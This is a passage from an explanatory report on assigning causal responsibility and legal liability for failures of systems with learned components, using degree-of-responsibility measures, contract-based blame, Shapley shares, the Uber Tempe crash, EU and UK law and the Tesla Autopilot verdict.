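Without timestamps, investigators could match a command to the wrong image, because a system may start processing a new image before it has acted on the last one. They also need the raw images, because an obstacle that the network missed leaves no trace in the interface data. For the retailer's agent, the equivalent record is the conversation, any text that tools returned, each tool call and the facts the gate used. A language model may respond differently to the same input, so investigators have to rerun it many times and count how often the failure recurs.

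### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

The third step relies on the simplest test for a cause, by which a factor caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. This test can fail when several factors contribute. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* describes an election that one candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the result, so by this test nobody's vote caused it.

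Halpern and Pearl's theory of actual causality solves this problem by allowing changes to other factors before the test. A factor is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- The factor and the outcome both occurred.
- After some set of changes to other factors, the outcome depends on this one. Those changes must not prevent the outcome while the factor itself stays as it was, even if investigators hold events between the factor and the outcome at their actual values.
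- The factor includes nothing superfluous.

In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle. Her throw is still a cause, because the outcome depends on it if we suppose Billy does not throw. Billy's throw is not a cause, but the analysis is correct on this point only if the model includes whose rock hit the bottle. In a model with only the two throws and the broken bottle, both throws count as causes.

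Chockler and Halpern measure how close a cause was to being decisive. If k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on it, then

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

A factor that is not a cause scores 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before one more vote could change the result, so each voter scores 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each of the six winning votes is decisive and scores 1. Chockler (2016) writes in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people assign responsibility.

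### A worked example

Suppose a car crashes if its controller commands a dangerous action and the monitor does not block it. The monitor blocks the command only if perception reports the obstacle and the monitor's rule is right:

crash = dangerous command ∧ ¬(obstacle reported ∧ rule right)

In the first version of the crash, the controller commands a dangerous action, perception misses the obstacle, and the rule is right. Either a safe command or a correct obstacle report would have prevented the crash, so the controller and perception each score 1, while the rule scores 0.

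Suppose the rule was also wrong, for example because it assumed too short a braking distance. A safe command would still have prevented the crash, so the controller's score stays at 1. But correcting perception alone would not have helped, because the monitor would still have let the unsafe command through. Perception scores 1/2 because correcting it prevents the crash only after one other change, correcting the rule. The rule scores 1/2 for the same reason.

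The scores are not percentages of the responsibility, since they add up to 2 in both versions and to 6 in the 6–5 election. A low score also does not mean that a part worked well. Perception made the same mistake in both versions, and its score halved only because the monitor also had a fault.

The controller scores 1 both times, yet it breached no contract. The Simplex architecture is meant to keep the car safe whatever the learned controller does, so no contract required the controller's commands to be safe. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (Datta, Garg and colleagues, 2015) gives the opposite example, from the film *Flight*. A pilot breaks the rules by drinking and taking cocaine before a flight, but the plane goes into a dive because maintenance staff had not replaced a part when it was due. The paper therefore separates finding causes from assigning blame, which also depends on choice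 and intention.

The scores depend on how investigators model the system. The calculation assumed that the controller would have given the same command if perception had reported the obstacle. If the controller would have braked instead, correcting perception alone prevents the crash even when the rule is wrong, and perception scores 1 in both versions. The wrong rule still scores 1/2, because the crash depends on the rule if we change the obstacle report but keep the dangerous command. The model in which the controller brakes is usually better when the controller and the monitor share a perception network.

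Investigators may also be unsure what happened. Suppose the log does not show which version of the rule was running, and they think there is a 20% chance that it was the faulty one. In the original model, perception's expected score is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.9. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as a similar average, weighted by how likely the person thought each possibility was before acting. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle holds a live bullet, the marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0. If none of them knows which rifle it is, and each thinks all ten are equally likely, every marksman has a degree of blame of 1/10.

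### Blame based on contracts

Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refinement of actual causality that considers what is normal, because normality affects what people call a cause. Datta and colleagues treat each program's prescribed behaviour as normal. Contract-based methods go further and count only the parts that breached their contracts as possible causes.

Investigators of medical device failures often cannot look inside the devices or repeat the event. *Contract-based Blame Assignment by Trace Analysis* (Wang, Ayoub and colleagues, 2013) presents a method for finding the cause from the record. It reconstructs what would have happened if some of the suspected components had met their contracts, then assigns blame to the smallest sets of suspects whose correction would have prevented the failure in every possible reconstruction.

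In one example, a laser scalpel and a ventilator must never be on together, because the laser could start a fire in concentrated oxygen. A coordinator reads the patient's blood oxygen, which is above the threshold, so it should enable the laser and turn off the ventilator. It sends the opposite commands, but the laser's controller wrongly switches the laser on, leaving both devices on. Correcting the laser controller would have kept the laser off, and correcting the coordinator would have turned off the ventilator. Either repair would have prevented the failure, so the method identifies each part separately as a cause.

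For the car, the method never attributes the failure to the controller. If perception failed, the method identifies it as the only cause, even if the monitor's rule was also wrong. The record contains no breach by the monitor because perception reported no obstacle, so even a correct monitor would have let the command through. Wang and colleagues assume that a part without a recorded breach would also behave correctly with other inputs, so in their reconstruction, correcting perception makes the monitor block the command.

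Rerunning the case with the monitor's real code would expose the mistake, because the car would crash again. Because the monitor is transparent, investigators can also read its rule and test it on inputs that never occurred before the accident.

An earlier framework shows why investigators have to recalculate what happens downstream of a corrected part. *Causality Analysis in Contract Violation* (Gössler, Le Métayer and Raclet, 2010) proposed a formal way to link breaches of contract to a failure. Wang and colleagues interpret the framework as keeping the recorded inputs and outputs of every part that worked correctly. Their counterexample adds a device after the laser controller and another after the ventilator controller, and each device only forwards the signal it receives. Both controllers send the wrong signal, but the safety property now concerns only the laser.

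The ventilator controller cannot have caused the violation, but the framework still counts it as a cause. The device downstream of it worked correctly, so the framework keeps that device's recorded input, the wrong signal, unchanged. No reconstruction can then contain a correct ventilator controller. The framework counts a part as a cause if the safety property holds in every reconstruction where that part is correct, which is vacuously true when no such reconstruction exists. Wang and colleagues let the corrected signal pass downstream and count only the laser controller as a cause.

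Gössler and Aştefănoaei (2014), in *Blaming in Component-Based Real-Time Systems*, address the same problem for systems in which timing matters. In their example, three processes take turns using a resource. Two take it too early, but only one of these clashes with another process. If investigators correct only that process's record, it no longer matches the resource's record of when the process took the resource. The method therefore keeps only the part of each record that could also have occurred without the suspected component's breach, then considers every continuation that the specifications allow. They demonstrated it on models of a pacemaker and a chemical reactor.

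### Dividing responsibility into shares

The Shapley value from game theory divides responsibility for a crash into shares that add up to one. If someone corrects the parts one at a time in a random order, a part's share is the probability that its correction is the one that prevents the crash.

When the controller, perception and the rule have all failed, they can be corrected in six possible orders. Correcting the controller is what prevents the crash unless both other parts are corrected first, which happens in two orders, so the controller's share is 4/6. Correcting perception prevents the crash only if it comes second, after the rule, and correcting the rule does so only if it comes second, after perception, so each has a share of 1/6. The table compares the three methods, using the original model of the car.

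| Faults besides the dangerous command | Method | Controller | Perception | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Perception | Shapley share | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Perception | Contract-based blame | No | Yes | No |
| Perception and rule | Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Perception and rule | Shapley share | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Perception and rule | Contract-based blame | No | Yes | No |

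Shapley shares give the most responsibility to the controller when all three parts fail, although it is the only part that has no guarantee about its behavior. Unlike the degree of responsibility, however, they take into account whether a part belongs to more than one group that can cause the outcome. In an example from *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021), players 1 and 3 can together bring about an outcome, and so can players 2 and 3. All three have a degree of 1/2, but player 3 has a larger Shapley value because it belongs to both pairs. The degree of responsibility can be compared between different accidents, while a Shapley share only compares the parties to one accident.

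In *Who is Responsible?* (2024), Niu, Zhang and colleagues calculated Shapley shares of responsibility for the vehicles in three simulated crashes, based on scenarios from the US road-safety agency. They divided each road into 8 to 12 cells. For every moment before the crash, they calculated how likely a collision would have been if some of the drivers had chosen the safest action. In two crashes, one vehicle received all the responsibility. In the third, a car making a U-turn collided with a motorcycle, and each received half because either could have stopped. The method ignores traffic law, which usually requires the driver making the U-turn to give way.

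The two crashes with two vehicles took at most 3 seconds to analyse, and the one with three vehicles took 88 seconds. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles, but Niu and colleagues propose approximations that reduce it.

### Experiments with neural driving controllers

Investigators can rerun a crash hundreds of times in a simulator. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, studied 32 simulated crashes of a car steered by a neural network that used LiDAR to avoid obstacles. For each crash, they looked for the smallest set of obstacles that would still cause it with all the others removed. A rerun counted as the same crash only if the car hit the same obstacle as before, because removing an obstacle can lead to a different crash. They also excluded obstacles that the car had not sensed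 before it crashed.

An exhaustive search tries every subset of the sensed obstacles. A faster search first removes obstacles at random over repeated runs to estimate each one's degree of responsibility for the crash. It then puts the obstacles back, starting with those estimated to be most responsible, until the crash recurs. An optional last step tries every subset of the restored obstacles to find a smaller set that explains the crash. Each row of the table gives medians for eight crashes, with 200 random runs.

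| Obstacles on the track | Obstacles in the smallest explanation | Runs, exhaustive search | Runs, faster search with last step | Runs, faster search without last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 237 | 205 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 192 | 342 | 206 |
| 12 | 3 | 1,024 | 335 | 207 |
| 15 | 3 | 1,152 | 399 | 207 |

The faster search is worthwhile only for the more crowded tracks, where it needed about a third as many runs as the exhaustive search. Without its last step, the number of runs hardly rose with the number of obstacles, but its explanations contained a median of 5 to 7.5 obstacles. Doing fewer random runs can also increase the total. With 100 random runs, the full search took 1,261 runs for 15 obstacles, more than the exhaustive search.

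Removing an obstacle is a drastic change, and often many different removals would prevent the same crash. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, move obstacles instead. An obstacle scores 1/(1 + d), where d is the size of the smallest change that prevents the crash, involves moving that obstacle and includes no superfluous moves. In one crash, removing any one of five obstacles would have prevented it, so all five had a degree of responsibility of 1. The scores based on moving obstacles ranged from 0.36 to 0.90, and the three highest belonged to the three obstacles that could cause the crash by themselves.

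Yaacov and colleagues tested this on 1,500 crashes, 100 for each of 15 kinds of track in two driving simulators. Each crash involved 10 to 14 obstacles, all sensed by the car. With 14 obstacles, there are 16,384 subsets to consider. Finding an explanation consistently took fewer runs with the new scores than with the old ones. Because a crash can have several explanations, they also measured how early each ranking covered all of them, on a scale from 0 to 1. The new ranking scored higher in 74 of the 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles and tied in the other. On one short, narrow track with 14 obstacles, the measure rose from 0.14 to 0.30.

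Both experiments identify the obstacles that led to a crash, but not the part of the car that failed. Investigators could use the same kind of search on the parts by replacing perception with the simulator's true positions, or the monitor with a corrected version. Four parts give only 16 combinations of original and replacement parts, so computing time would rarely be a problem. It is harder to specify what each corrected part should do. The simulator provides the correct output for perception, but no contract defines the correct command for the learned controller. The results also apply to a real accident only if the simulator reproduces it accurately.

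### When the specification was wrong

Contract-based methods assume that a system is safe if all its parts meet their contracts. Gössler and Aştefănoaei make this an explicit condition, so every failure means that at least one part breached its contract. Wang and colleagues show how an analysis can miss a suspect without this condition. If the coordinator's contract in their example had mistakenly allowed the commands it sent, the analysis would have ruled out the coordinator and attributed the failure entirely to the laser controller.

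Sometimes no part is at fault. The braking car described earlier switched to its fallback controller 53 metres from an obstacle and still crashed because the road was wet. If the fallback's contract only requires it to apply the brakes fully, every part worked as specified, and the error was in the world model.

Investigators can still look for changes that would have prevented the crash. The monitor could have switched at 80 metres, the operator could have kept the car off wet roads, or the manufacturer could have fitted tyres with more grip. Any one of these would have been enough, so the absence of each scores 1. Neither these equal scores nor the record determines which precautions somebody should have taken.

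If the system's overall specification is wrong, the record may not show a failure. For example, if the retailer's formal rule mistakenly names the list price instead of the amount paid, the gate follows the rule and allows a $100 refund for the $60 lamp. Investigators can detect this error only by comparing the refund with something outside the formal rule, such as the written policy.

The written policy may be unclear too, for instance about whether "the amount paid" includes delivery. Investigators can analyse the case under both readings, but they cannot tell from the data whether anything went wrong until the retailer, or a court ruling on liability, decides what the policy meant.

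## Assigning responsibility to developers, suppliers and operators

A court may find that the retailer's gate caused a wrong refund, but it can only order a person or a company to pay for it. Causal responsibility, which the degree of responsibility measures, is about whether a factor contributed to an outcome. Moral blame also depends on what someone could foresee and control. Legal liability determines who has to pay compensation or face punishment, and people can be liable even if they did nothing blameworthy.

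Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020), in *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models*, give the example of a driver who falls unconscious and causes an accident without being responsible for it. A component cannot be responsible either, because it cannot understand a duty or choose to neglect it. Most people seem to judge this way. In experiments the paper describes, a plant owner told two gardeners which fertiliser to use. When a gardener used the wrong one and plants died, participants almost always named the gardener, not the fertiliser, as the cause, and did so more often if the gardener had acted on purpose.

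People write every component's contract. Suppose a supplier promises that the taxiing network's estimates are accurate to within a metre in daylight, and an aircraft manufacturer accepts this and designs a monitor around it. If the network is wrong by 3 metres at noon, the supplier has broken its promise. If the manufacturer approved the aircraft for night use, the manufacturer is responsible for that decision. If an airline ignored a clear ban on night use, much of the blame moves to the airline, although the manufacturer might have foreseen this and prevented the system from starting in the dark.

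The same reasoning applies to a learned controller that has no contract, like the one in the monitored car. Whoever decided that its commands did not need to be safe must take responsibility for the monitor that was supposed to make them safe.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV with Uber's own automated driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The table shows the last six seconds before impact, as reconstructed in the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

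| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
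| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The NTSB does not describe the classifier's inner workings, but this is the part of a driving system that developers usually train, so it was probably opaque. What the software did with each classification followed rules that an engineer could have read:

- When an object's classification changed, the software ignored its earlier positions in predicting where it would go.
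- It treated objects classified as "other" as stationary, and disregarded them unless they were directly in the SUV's path.
- It did not consider that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might intend to cross. It could infer this from her movement, but only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.
- If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or building up the braking faster than 5 m/s³, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber wanted to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms and expected the operator to act, but the system gave no alert when the delay began.
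- If braking within those limits could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the SUV gradually. It did not brake hard to soften the impact.

The recorded speeds give a rough estimate of how much these rules mattered. At 20 m/s (45 mph), a car that keeps to both braking limits needs about 42 metres to stop, so it must start braking 2.1 seconds before it would reach the obstacle. By then, the system had been detecting Herzberg for 3.5 seconds. Her earlier positions showed that she was moving across the road. Even if the software had kept these positions, that might not have been enough, because it also assumed that vehicles and bicycles follow their lanes.

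The one-second delay began when the SUV was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Immediate braking within both limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35 mph. If deceleration had reached 7 m/s² at once, the impact speed would have fallen to about 18 mph. Removing the delay would therefore have made little difference unless Uber had also relaxed the limit on how quickly braking could build up.

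Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and there was no way to prioritize conflicting braking commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with the factory system on. The system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which braking command takes priority.

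Uber ran a simulation too, using its software from September 2018. The new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But Uber had changed the prediction and braking rules as well, so this result doesn't show which change would have prevented the crash.

### The operator and the company

Video from inside the SUV shows that the operator was looking down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the vehicle was moving. Her last glance down began 6 seconds before the impact and lasted 5 seconds. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and could probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe.

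Uber could have foreseen this kind of failure. In the ten months before the crash, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, yet rarely reviewed the cabin videos. In autumn 2017, it reduced the crew from two to one. It had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing. The NTSB also notes that people are bad at watching for rare failures and get worse at it as the automation improves.

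| What went wrong | Kind of failure | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable classification | Probably learned | Uber's developers |
| Earlier positions ignored | Readable rule | Uber's developers |
| No expectation that pedestrians cross away from crosswalks | Readable rule | Uber's developers |
| Braking delayed, then too weak | Readable rule | Uber's developers |
| Factory braking switched off | Documented setting | Uber, with Volvo's cooperation |
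| Operator not watching the road | Human conduct | The operator, and Uber through supervision |
| No effective safety management | Organisation | Uber's managers |

Most of the technical failures were therefore in parts of the software that reviewers could read. A better classifier might have prevented the crash, but so might better rules for handling uncertain classifications. Reviewers could have found the dangerous combination of the classifier and the existing rules by asking what the software would do if an object's label kept changing.

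The NTSB names the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

The criminal case ended with one conviction. Polk (2019), a prosecutor from a neighbouring county, found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but gave no detailed reasons in her letter. Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019). Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. Her lawyers said she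 had been reading work messages on another phone, not watching the show, and argued that Uber should share the blame.

### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines can leave nobody to blame. He reasoned that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control its behaviour. In his view, users never have this ability, and makers eventually lose it if the machine keeps learning.

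Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes a different danger, that the person nearest an automated system can take the blame for its failures even if they had little control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver, that person can protect the reputation of the technology and its maker.

Others reply that designers and companies remain answerable. Deborah Johnson, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), argues that the technology does not make a responsibility gap inevitable, because people decide how to design it, when to release it and who must answer for it. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), distinguish gaps in blame from gaps in the duty to explain a decision or to prevent harm. A company may owe an explanation and a repair even when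 no employee deserves blame.

The Tempe crash gives Matthias little support. Uber could predict that labels would sometimes be wrong and that people would cross outside crosswalks, even if nobody could have predicted that exact sequence of labels. Its vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, and it trained its operators to watch for such pedestrians. A responsibility gap is more plausible when developers have tested a network carefully and it still fails in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed.

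Elish's concept fits the crash better, since the only person convicted was the operator in the driver's seat. It does not fit perfectly, because she had enough time to act and had been told not to use her phone. She was partly to blame, but Uber had removed the other safeguards and relied on her as the last one.

### Liability for defective products in the EU

Product liability law can compensate victims without settling who was to blame. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024), an injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, so the developer of an AI system can be liable as a manufacturer.

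Suppose a car maker buys a perception network, and a defect in the network injures a cyclist. The cyclist can claim full compensation from either company, and the one that pays can seek a contribution from the other under national law. The supplier avoids liability if it proves that the defect resulted from the car's design or the car maker's instructions, for example because the car maker used a network at night that was built for daylight. A contract between the companies cannot reduce what they owe the cyclist.

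Other provisions deal with problems that are common in opaque and frequently updated systems:

- If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence as required, the court must presume that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. The company can rebut either presumption.
- A manufacturer that controls a product's software remains liable for defects caused by later updates, or by the lack of an update needed for safety.
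- A third party's conduct does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, although the victim's own negligence can.

The recitals of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024, text prepared for signature), which guide its interpretation, are more explicit about AI. They name machine learning as a possible source of excessive difficulty, and claimants do not have to explain how an AI system works to qualify for the easier standard. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration, so a company in Uber's position could not rely on a warning to stay alert.

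Part of Matthias's responsibility gap remains because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. Member states may remove this defence, in which case the victim receives compensation even if nobody could have known about the defect.

The directive gives the retailer's customers little protection. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or personal data, but not purely financial losses. A customer who receives $60 too little would have to rely on contract or consumer law.

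The rules also depend on national legislation. According to an update to LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025), Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted their laws by August 2026, and eight other countries had published bills. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* reports no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain, so some countries may miss the deadline.

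### Duties before an accident

The EU AI Act of 2024 imposes duties before anyone has suffered harm. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which would probably include the vancomycin dosing device. The provider, the company that markets the system under its own name, must manage the system's risks and design it for logging and human oversight. A component supplier must agree in writing with the provider on what information and technical access the provider will receive, though many free and open-source components are exempt from this requirement. The deployer, in this case a hospital, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the device, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the hospital substantially modifies the device, it takes on the provider's duties.

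The Act leaves most requirements for cars and aircraft to their own safety laws. An ordinary refund agent is not on its list of high-risk uses, though customers must be able to tell they are dealing with an AI system. The high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

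The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires each authorised self-driving vehicle to have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, that is responsible for how it drives. While the vehicle drives itself, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives. That person must still respond when the vehicle signals them to take over, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. For journeys without such a person, a licensed operator oversees the vehicle. It is a crime for these companies to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false safety information.

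This makes it harder to blame the person in the driver's seat for the system's failures. But the immunity covers only authorised vehicles, so it would not have protected the operator of a test vehicle like Uber's. The Act needs further regulations, and the government has aimed to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027.

### The Tesla Autopilot verdict

In April 2019, a driver in Florida dropped his phone and bent down to look for it while his Tesla's Autopilot was on. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, killing a 22-year-old woman and severely injuring her boyfriend. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so the driver was supposed to keep watching the road. The judge's pretrial opinion mentioned a Tesla video stating that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons" (Marquette Law School, *Tesla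 to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*).

In August 2025, a Miami jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, including about $43 million from Tesla, and ordered the company to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. The law firm WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla* describes this as the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a wrongful death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

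The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The appeal was still pending in the summer, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), which objects that the verdict would require manufacturers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) also supports Tesla, arguing that the company's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages.

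The EU directive would handle compensation differently. If a court found the car defective, the victims could claim the full amount from the manufacturer even though the driver was inattentive. The manufacturer might then try to recover part of it from the driver.

### What a supplier contract should record

A legal contract between companies can include the technical contract for a component, to make clear who promised what. For the taxiing network, it should state the camera model, the lighting and weather conditions, the maximum error, and the evidence that the network stays within that limit. It should also state what the supplier expects of the rest of the system, such as a monitor with a separate position sensor or an attentive operator. Someone at the manufacturer should sign off on each assumption. If the integration disables an existing safeguard, as Uber's did, the contract should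 record who approved the change and what replaces the safeguard.

Logs should contain the interface data that investigators need, along with operator alerts and interventions by the monitor. Raw sensor data take up much more space, so the companies might keep them only from around each incident or intervention. Keeping logs for six months is not enough for liability purposes, because victims can generally bring claims under the EU directive for up to ten years after a product reaches the market, and up to 25 if an injury is slow to appear. The supplier also needs access to the logs, since it may have to prove that a defect came from the manufacturer's design. The contract should name the people who review the logs during normal operation. Kacianka and colleagues point out that people can't exercise oversight unless they know it is their job, and Uber's unwatched videos are an example.

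The supplier should identify each updated version of the network by its hash and explain what has changed. The contract should specify who repeats the tests of the network together with its monitor, who may install the update, and how quickly the supplier must fix a dangerous fault. If the manufacturer switches to a cheaper camera, it should tell the supplier before relying on the old error limit. The companies also need to agree on how long the supplier will provide safety updates and what happens to the aircraft afterwards.

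Finally, the contract should divide the cost of compensation between the companies. The supplier could pay when the network exceeds its error limit under the agreed conditions, and the manufacturer could pay when it uses the network outside them. The contract also needs a rule for accidents in which both companies broke their promises. The degree of responsibility, Shapley shares and contract-based blame can give different results, so the companies should choose a method before they know which one favours them.
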